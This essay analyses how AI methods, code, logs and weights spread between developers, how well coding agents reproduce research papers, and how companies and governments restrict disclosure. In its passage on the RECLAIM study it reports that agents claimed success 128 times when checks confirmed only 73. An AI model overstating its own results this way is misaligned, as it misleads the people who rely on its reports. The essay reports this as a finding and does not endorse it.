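Some engineering helps almost everyone. FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford released in 2022, is fast chip-level code for attention. Ordinary code wrote the whole table of comparisons between tokens to the chip's main memory and read it back. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that table has 67 million entries, and each layer needs many such tables. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit in a much smaller and faster memory. This works because attention computes a weighted average, Σ*e*^*s* *v* / Σ*e*^*s*, where *s* is a score and *v* a value. The program can add to both sums one block at a time. The answer is the same apart from rounding, and GPT-2 trained about three times faster.

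A student with one GPU can install FlashAttention and get most of the benefit, but such code quickly becomes outdated. FlashAttention's second version reached only about 35% of an H100's peak speed because its developers had written it for older chips. A third version, released in 2024, reached 75%.

DeepSeek's infrastructure releases of February 2025 helped a narrower group, because most of the code is of little use to anyone who isn't training or serving a large mixture-of-experts model on Nvidia's H800 or similar chips. Over a week, the company published code for running its compressed attention, sending tokens to experts on other chips, multiplying numbers at low precision, reducing idle time in a pipeline and reading data quickly from many disks. The core of the low-precision code is about 300 lines long. In April, DeepSeek said it would not release its whole inference engine because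 the code depended too heavily on the company's own systems, which means outsiders would have had to rebuild much of it.

Training logs help other teams handle failures and avoid mistakes. Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, which records at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines in two months. A team with similar trouble can learn from it that such failures are normal and which remedies Meta's engineers tried. Logs also record mistakes that a finished paper might leave out. In 2025, Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens when it found that chips sharing a layer had all started from the same random numbers. It fixed the bug and restarted the training. The abandoned run had used about 1.8×10²² FLOP, nearly twice the compute budget of the smallest actor in the earlier examples, so a warning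 like this could help that actor more than a new method would.

Some open projects, such as Olmo 3, publish nearly their whole training recipe. Stanford's Marin project also runs its experiments in public, and its log for a 32-billion-parameter model records several failed attempts to stop loss spikes before a change to the attention layers worked. These recipes make it much easier to train a model of that size. They contain less about the problems that appear at a trillion parameters, which few open projects have the chips to study.

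### The diffusion cascade

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" to describe how related outputs spread first and make it easier to build a model that its developer has kept closed. These outputs include datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of how to divide work between chips. Each may look harmless alone, but it saves a follower one of the tasks in building the large model.

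Nvidia's Megatron-LM helped other developers build models like GPT-3, although OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3. Nvidia released the program in 2019 with an 8-billion-parameter model largely based on OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2021, Nvidia and its partners extended it to train models of GPT-3's size and larger efficiently, and described their methods. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM, AI21's Jurassic-1 and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model all used code from it. Sid Black, who worked on EleutherAI's model, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was frustrating to extend but "really fast".

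OpenAI's secrecy about its software therefore gave it a fairly short advantage. Nvidia sells more chips when more customers can train large models, so it had a strong reason to supply the software that OpenAI withheld. A frontier developer that withholds training code can expect chip makers and cloud companies to release substitutes, unless the code deals with a problem that only a few of their customers have.

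OPT-175B gives a rough idea of how much all this helped. Its final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's had two years earlier ($1.7 million against $12 million), and Cottier estimated that the core team had 11 people instead of 25. But Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. If Meta got that full benefit, better chips cut the cost by a factor of six, and better software and everything else cut it by only a further factor of about 1.2. The same calculation for the cost of total compute, including trial and error, gives a factor of about 1.4. Cottier's intervals are too wide to rely on either factor, but published code seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the lower cost.

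Meta's smaller team is better evidence for the cascade, though some of the difference in size arose because Meta was copying a known design, while OpenAI had to decide what to build. Cottier also estimated how far money could replace experience in 2022. With a compute budget of about $2 million, replicating GPT-3 took engineers and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more failed runs and less efficient training, and needed only around four people with two years of relevant experience between them. By these estimates, a lack of know-how would have added about $8 million to the cost, which a rich newcomer could afford but a university group could not.

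### Know-how and staff movement

Following published instructions is harder than it sounds. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes a researcher's attempts to reproduce 255 papers, of which 162 succeeded. He did not use the original authors' code. Code doesn't guarantee success either, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data that succeeded for only a quarter of them. (The two rates aren't comparable, because the papers and the standards of success differed.)

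Papers omit details because space is limited, authors seldom report failed attempts, and some choices seem too obvious to mention. Other knowledge is hard to write down. An engineer who has watched several large training runs may recognise when a small rise in the loss will pass and when to go back to a checkpoint. A log records the decision but may omit the signs that led to it.

This tacit knowledge moves when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders included former OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-3 and on the scaling laws. The company was founded in 2021, and by the end of that year it had published experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. It also needed money, and had raised $124 million, but few newcomers with that much money could have moved so quickly. These departures from OpenAI spread the capability and also intensified racing, because they created another frontier developer.

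AI companies pay large sums for experienced people, which suggests how much they value them. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. Companies that hire from rivals are paying for future ideas as well as knowledge of the rival's methods, and outsiders can't tell how much they pay for each. California, where most of these companies have their main offices, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees aren't allowed to take documents, but they can use their general skills at a competitor the next day.

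Trade-secret cases show what people consider worth copying. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to prosecutors, he had told investors in China that his company would replicate Google's platform. *Protecting Our Edge*, Jensen's testimony to Congress, describes an earlier case in the chip industry. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, won over $800 million in a trade-secret case against Xtal, a start-up founded by a former ASML engineer. But people linked to Xtal had already taken more than two million lines of code, and a related company in China later received official support.

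Both cases concern large, detailed engineering systems, which fits the idea that such systems are valuable and slow to rebuild. The cases may also give a biased picture, because an employee who remembers which optimiser worked leaves no evidence for a court, unlike one who has to copy two million lines of code as files.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied both kinds of loss with the help of 20 experts. They listed 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights and defined five levels of attacker, from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a major state operation with up to $1 billion. Even the weakest attackers can use several of the human and organisational routes, because these depend on lapses by the company and its staff. Companies rarely report such leaks, so this finding rests on the experts' judgement.

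The main recommended protection is to divide knowledge so that fewer people have all of it. Basic measures impose little burden, but the strictest would restrict researchers' travel and conversations and slow their work. A developer in a race might therefore refuse the strictest measures even if it considered its methods valuable. They would also do little about staff who leave knowing how to run a large cluster.

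### Whether coding agents can supply the missing engineering

AI coding agents can now write and run much of the software that researchers leave out of their papers. If agents can rebuild a method from its description, withholding the code does less to stop others from using the method.

Early results were weak. *PaperBench* (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the papers' original authors helped write the marking schemes. The best agent at the time earned about 21% of the marks. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public competition that had cut the time to train a small GPT-2 from 45 minutes to under three. They gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next, scoring them by

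(*t*₁ − *t*′) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂)

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the training times of the old and new records and *t*′ is the agent's time. An agent that cut a 10-minute run to 9 minutes, when people had reached 8, would score 50%.

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 46% when given every kind of hint together. Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, helped this agent much more than a description in the style of a short paper, though neither included the finished code. The agent recovered 40% to 43% of the speed-up with pseudocode and 12% to 25% with the description. Other models did not all show this pattern.

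The models in those tests are now well out of date. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they set a result to reproduce, a tolerance and a compute budget, and had another model check the agent's logs and files. The strongest agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on papers without code, reproducing 15%.

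Releasing code seems to make reproduction about three times as likely. But each group contained different papers, and those without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. Agents may also have seen some of the released code in training. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents can do.

Failed attempts used on average 29% of their budgets, so lack of compute was not the agents' main problem. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents claimed success 128 times, but the checks confirmed only 73 successes. A careful engineer would catch many of these mistakes, so an agent with some supervision could probably do considerably better.

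Repeated attempts might also help, since each cost only about $12. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would cost about $120 and have a 72% chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because an agent that misunderstands a paper once may do so every time. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the results don't show how much repetition would help.

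People working with agents had a similar success rate in a much larger exercise. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited coding agents to reproduce the main claims of every paper at another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, fully reproduced 266 (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so part of the difficulty is knowing whether a reproduction has worked.

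Agents do much better when they mainly have to run existing code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of 54 papers from the code supplied, while OpenAI's Codex reproduced 36%. The gap between these two leading products suggests that one agent's success rate is a poor predictor of another's.

Developers can train agents to fill in missing details. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, removed figures from 100 well-known papers and asked agents to recreate each figure within an hour on a seventh of a GPU. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, to plan the work and direct GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. On scientific papers kept out of training, an AI judge rated the quality of Faraday's work 8% higher on average than that of GPT-5.5 alone and 6% higher than that of Claude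 Opus 4.8. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher. If the result holds, a fairly small model can learn some of the judgement that researchers pick up through experience.

All of these experiments are small. The largest budget in RECLAIM was 96 hours on one H100, roughly 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP, and agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at papers with that budget. None of the tests required an agent to keep thousands of chips working for a month. An agent could write the software for that, but the user would still need a large cluster to test it. Withholding code therefore protects a small-scale method less than it used to, especially if the paper contains pseudocode and numbers to check against. Withholding cluster software still offers some protection against people without a cluster, but they have little use for it anyway.

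The people most likely to benefit from agents are those who have chips but can't find experienced engineers. In Cottier's estimates, compute for a typical GPT-3-like model cost about 16 times as much as labour, so agents doing all the work for free would have cut the total by only about 6%. But expertise was still a major obstacle, because even groups with money couldn't quickly get people who knew how to do the work. A government or company with a new cluster could use agents to make up for that shortage, but a group without chips still couldn't train the model.

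## What disclosure policies withhold and publish

Developers usually publish some information about a model and withhold the rest. They may announce its benchmark scores and sell access to the model while keeping the training methods and weights secret. Governments have mostly tried to control weights, though a few proposals would also restrict research papers.

### Developers' rules

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the best-known early case of selective release. OpenAI described the model and its results but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, comments and reviews. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It never released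 the training data.

Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, which would make partial publication futile. The staged release therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, although OpenAI took nine to release its own full model.

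OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report gave test scores and showed that OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a 10,000th of the compute. The report omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. That month OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, as quoted in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI has since become slightly more open, releasing the weights of two smaller reasoning models in August 2025, but it still keeps its best models closed.

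Cottier had expected this trend. The developers of the nine models he studied in 2022 almost always published the architecture and training settings, but they released code, data and weights less often or much later. He thought companies published these details partly to make their results credible and partly to attract researchers, who want recognition for their work. He estimated that the published settings saved an imitator of GPT-3 about 8% of its compute costs, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers would become more closed on average, and GPT-4 appeared a few months later.

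Google changed its rules at about the same time. It had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 and was concerned that some had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Under the 2023 policy, researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use their findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fox Business. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had added a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A former researcher told the newspaper that the company had also stopped research that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. Google keeps Gemini's weights secret but releases those of its smaller Gemma models.

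In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic went further than Google and said that it generally doesn't publish research on improving capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also said that it had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic still publishes a lot of safety research and keeps its weights closed, but by 2026 it was announcing capability results as readily as its competitors, including figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If capability results drive racing, withholding methods while announcing results only partly serves Anthropic's stated aim of not speeding up progress.

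Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and architectures but withhold their training data, data-processing software and training code, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Publishing costs them revenue but has won them users and trust abroad. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it launched in March. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. But Chinese developers no longer release all their models openly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is closed, and Kimi K3's licence contains restrictions.

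### US export controls

American export controls don't apply to information that its owner has made freely available to the public. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions. A university or company can therefore post a new training method online without a licence, even if Chinese developers will read it the same day.

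In January 2025 the Biden administration added the first control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, which in effect wrote the marginal-risk argument into law. A company might therefore need a licence to send its secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to post the same file online. The rule also put no new limits on sharing training methods.

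The government never applied the rule. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to the government's auditor, GAO, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this announcement was only a press release. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026.

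The replacement restricts chips instead of weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The rule could therefore slow Chinese developers considerably, but it doesn't limit what anyone may publish.

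The government has also briefly restricted access to finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to a headline in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen government centre. A later issue reports that the department had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's core model by 6 July.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

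The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models. A year later, Kimi K3 raised the question of whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open models. On 22 July 2026, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government opposing a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

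Early coverage described a split between companies that sell closed models and companies that sell chips and cloud services. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites the New York Times as reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If that is right, OpenAI was publicly opposing restrictions while privately asking for some.

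Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed, as well as stronger chip controls and action against distillation. How much this differs from a ban depends on the tests. For example, if a model had to remain safe after a user removed its refusals, a capable open model might never pass, while a closed model whose owner monitors its users could pass.

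The White House preferred banning specific models to a general ban, according to the same New York Times report. By mid-October it had done little. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation. The response had consisted mostly of procurement bans, American companies' defences against distillation, and support for American open models.

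### China's draft export licences

China has started to consider limits of its own. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a speech that many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

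On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The draft distinguishes between kinds of research output more finely than the American rule did. For the most advanced models, exporters would need a licence for the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and techniques for making training or inference more efficient. A model would count as advanced if it met any of these conditions:

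- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts designs make this threshold hard to reach. DeepSeek would have had to train V4 Pro on 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used, to reach it. Four Chinese models, including K3, exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters. A developer could stay under that limit by making its next model slightly smaller, but the top-ten condition might still apply.

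The draft would probably restrict open releases less than this list suggests. It excludes technology that is already public, and the government promises automatic licences for open-source AI (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, developers have a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

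The draft would also prohibit exports from China of models trained on "core" national data and require licences for many of those trained on "important" data, even if the data never left the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, still described the list as a draft on 17 November, two days after the consultation closed. But one part, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register with the government before exporting any of the listed technologies, including when they license model weights for use abroad.

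Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can cut off open models but isn't doing so now. That seems right. An automatic licence puts little burden on developers, but once they need one, officials can stop granting it without a new law.

### Proposals to restrict research

Some proposals would restrict the research itself. In a 2024 action plan commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended limits on training compute and said the government should urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights. It also suggested that a new federal agency could explore blocking research that makes algorithms more efficient, but conceded that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

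In 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement under which member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and several kinds of research, including work on better methods for making frontier models, ways of training a model on scattered computers, and training methods suited to ordinary consumer hardware. MIRI targets the last two because inspectors who count chips in large data centres would miss training done in these ways.

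Both proposals restrict efficiency research because better methods would weaken a limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer that stays at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for three years will be able to do what takes about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP today. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the figure is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap.

Efficiency research is difficult to ban because it covers most of the field. A ban broad enough to protect the compute cap would have to include better data filters and chip-level code such as FlashAttention, which university groups can develop on a few chips. MIRI proposes several ways to verify compliance, but this kind of research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

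The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, made much milder recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, and research leaders to consider those harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and send risky papers to a separate review. These recommendations don't list any methods that researchers should withhold, so their effect depends on the reviewers. In 2023 the Partnership advised developers of frontier models to begin with restricted access or a staged release before considering open weights.

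### The policies compared

The table sorts these policies by kind of output. A dash means that the policy sets no specific rule for it.

| Policy | Capability results | Scaling results | Architecture | Training methods | Datasets | Model answers | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Published | Published | Mostly published | Withheld | Samples published | Partly published | Staged over nine months |
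| GPT-4 (2023) | Published | Partly published | Withheld | Mostly withheld | Withheld | Sold | Mostly withheld | Withheld |
| Google DeepMind (from 2025) | Published | Some delayed | Some delayed | Some delayed | Mostly withheld | Sold | Mostly withheld | Gemini withheld, Gemma published |
| Anthropic | Published | Generally withheld | Generally withheld | Generally withheld | Mostly withheld | Sold | Mostly withheld | Withheld |
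| Leading Chinese developers | Published | Often published | Published | Often published | Withheld | Sold | Partly published | Mostly published |
| US exemption for published research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | – | Exempt | Exempt |
| US rule of 2025 (rescinded) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Licence for the largest closed models |
| Chinese draft of 2026 | – | – | Licence | Licence | – | Exempt if sold as a service | Licence | Licence |
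| Gladstone AI plan | – | – | Possible limits | Possible limits | – | – | – | Possible ban |
| MIRI draft agreement | – | – | Research ban | Research ban | – | – | – | Limit on training compute |
| Partnership on AI | Risk review | Risk review | Risk review | Risk review | – | – | – | Staged or restricted at first |

All the developers publish capability results, and none of the government rules or restrictive proposals would stop them. Companies need these results to win customers, investors and staff. Weights attract the most regulation, probably because a law can easily define them as a file from a training run of a known size, whereas lawmakers would struggle to distinguish a dangerous training method from an ordinary idea.

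### When publication helps defenders

To judge whether publishing a piece of research reduces misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For each group, they ask whether it would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it has the skill and resources to use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to implement.

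The recipients who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on the output. A scientific insight helps highly capable groups that just missed finding it. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training.

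Arguments for full publication in AI often come from software security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. Disclosure tends to help defenders because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers might already have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

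Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are harder to fix than software flaws. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but telephone companies would have to monitor calls, and the program would sometimes flag genuine callers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors.

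Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would have made the discovery without publication. The defenders are sometimes large technology companies with their own AI researchers, so they are more likely than most attackers to make it themselves. In that case, publication mainly helps the attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant share of cases.

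Researchers often reply that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe set this argument aside and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful to a conference or a government writing a rule, but less so to a developer acting alone. Withholding a model does little good if a competitor releases a similar one four weeks later, as Z.ai did after Moonshot's release.

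Software security is a less reassuring comparison than it was in 2020, because fixing flaws quickly no longer protects users as well. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users had received them. The test also leaves out racing. A more efficient way to train large models may be useless to a criminal but still push frontier developers to move faster. The test also omits the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge could outweigh an increase in misuse.

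### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's work. According to the July 2026 letter, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Their safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* recounts that before turning to GLM-5.2 during the July attack, Hugging Face's staff tried Anthropic's Fable 5, whose safeguards failed to recognize their work as defensive. The incident shows a drawback of relying on suppliers who must guess a customer's intentions, though one incident doesn't show that open models help defenders overall.

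When competitors can't read each other's work, they repeat each other's mistakes. If DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla result secret, other companies might have kept training oversized models for longer. Someone who wants to slow down AI development might welcome that waste. But when a competitor repeats a mistake in safety work, such as a faulty safety test, it can endanger everyone.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If a few companies keep the best methods to themselves, governments and customers have to accept their terms. Closed models have led other developers to release open ones. The developers of OPT-175B and BLOOM both said they were responding to restricted access to models like GPT-3. Cottier expected such reactions to continue for at least five years, and suggested that Meta might keep up with the frontier and release its models. Chinese companies have since largely taken on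 that role.

Protecting methods from capable spies would place heavy demands on researchers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the strictest protections could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work. Some of these protections might take years to prepare and need government help.

Companies may also present commercial secrecy as a safety measure. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, and outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI use security risks to protect a business that depends on scarcity. It adds that Nvidia and Microsoft also have commercial motives, because they profit from chips and cloud services whichever model people use. The newspaper has its own interest in defending Chinese models, but companies on both sides do have commercial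 motives.

A safety explanation for secrecy is more convincing when the secrecy puts the company at a commercial disadvantage. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google had not released its chatbot LaMDA mainly because of ethical concerns. That caution is hard to explain as a commercial strategy, because it let OpenAI launch ChatGPT first. Commercial interest would more easily explain blocking papers that make Gemini look bad, as the former DeepMind researcher alleged.

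### Delay, staged release and vetted access

Delaying publication avoids some of the drawbacks of permanent secrecy, since outsiders can eventually check and use the work. Delays are also common. Cottier estimated that two key papers from the GPT-3 period were delayed by four and nine months. DeepMind published Gopher about a year after finishing it.

A delay can hold competitors back only until they find the result themselves. If a developer waits nine months and a competitor would have needed six, the delay slows the competitor by at most six months. Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3 and its scaling laws was also six months, so delaying their publication by nine months might have achieved no more than delaying it by six.

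If a developer delays all of its papers, followers that depend on them stay further behind for as long as the policy lasts. The table shows how much extra compute these followers would need to make up for the missing methods.

| Delay | If required compute halves every eight months | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Nine months | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |

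These figures are upper limits, since followers also make their own progress and no single developer publishes everything followers use. A delay could still give a leader useful time for safety tests, but it does nothing for safety if the leader spends that time training its next model.

Delaying publication of a dangerous method helps defenders only if somebody uses the time to prepare. A software maker can write a fix before researchers publish a flaw, but four months is very little time to change how banks verify their customers. A delay is therefore most useful when the developer warns the people who can respond and gives them enough detail to act.

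Staged release gives a developer a chance to stop before releasing a model's weights, which is irreversible. AISI and CAISI published their first tests of K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights. That was enough time to measure the model's hacking skills, but not for many companies to strengthen their defences. The tests had no legal force, so Moonshot could have released the weights whatever they found.

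Sharing research with vetted parties can preserve some outside scrutiny without full publication. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, first gave the larger version's weights only to researchers who asked by email and made them public several months later. This works poorly for weights that many people want. LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week of their release to researchers. Letting researchers use a model on the developer's own servers is safer, though it rules out some experiments.

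Frontier developers could also share sensitive methods only with each other. This would avoid repeated mistakes and keep the methods from smaller actors, but it would bring the leaders closer together in capability, which in the race model can make each less careful. Sharing safety tests and reports of attacks carries less of that risk, because a competitor can use them to fix its safeguards without learning how to train a stronger model.
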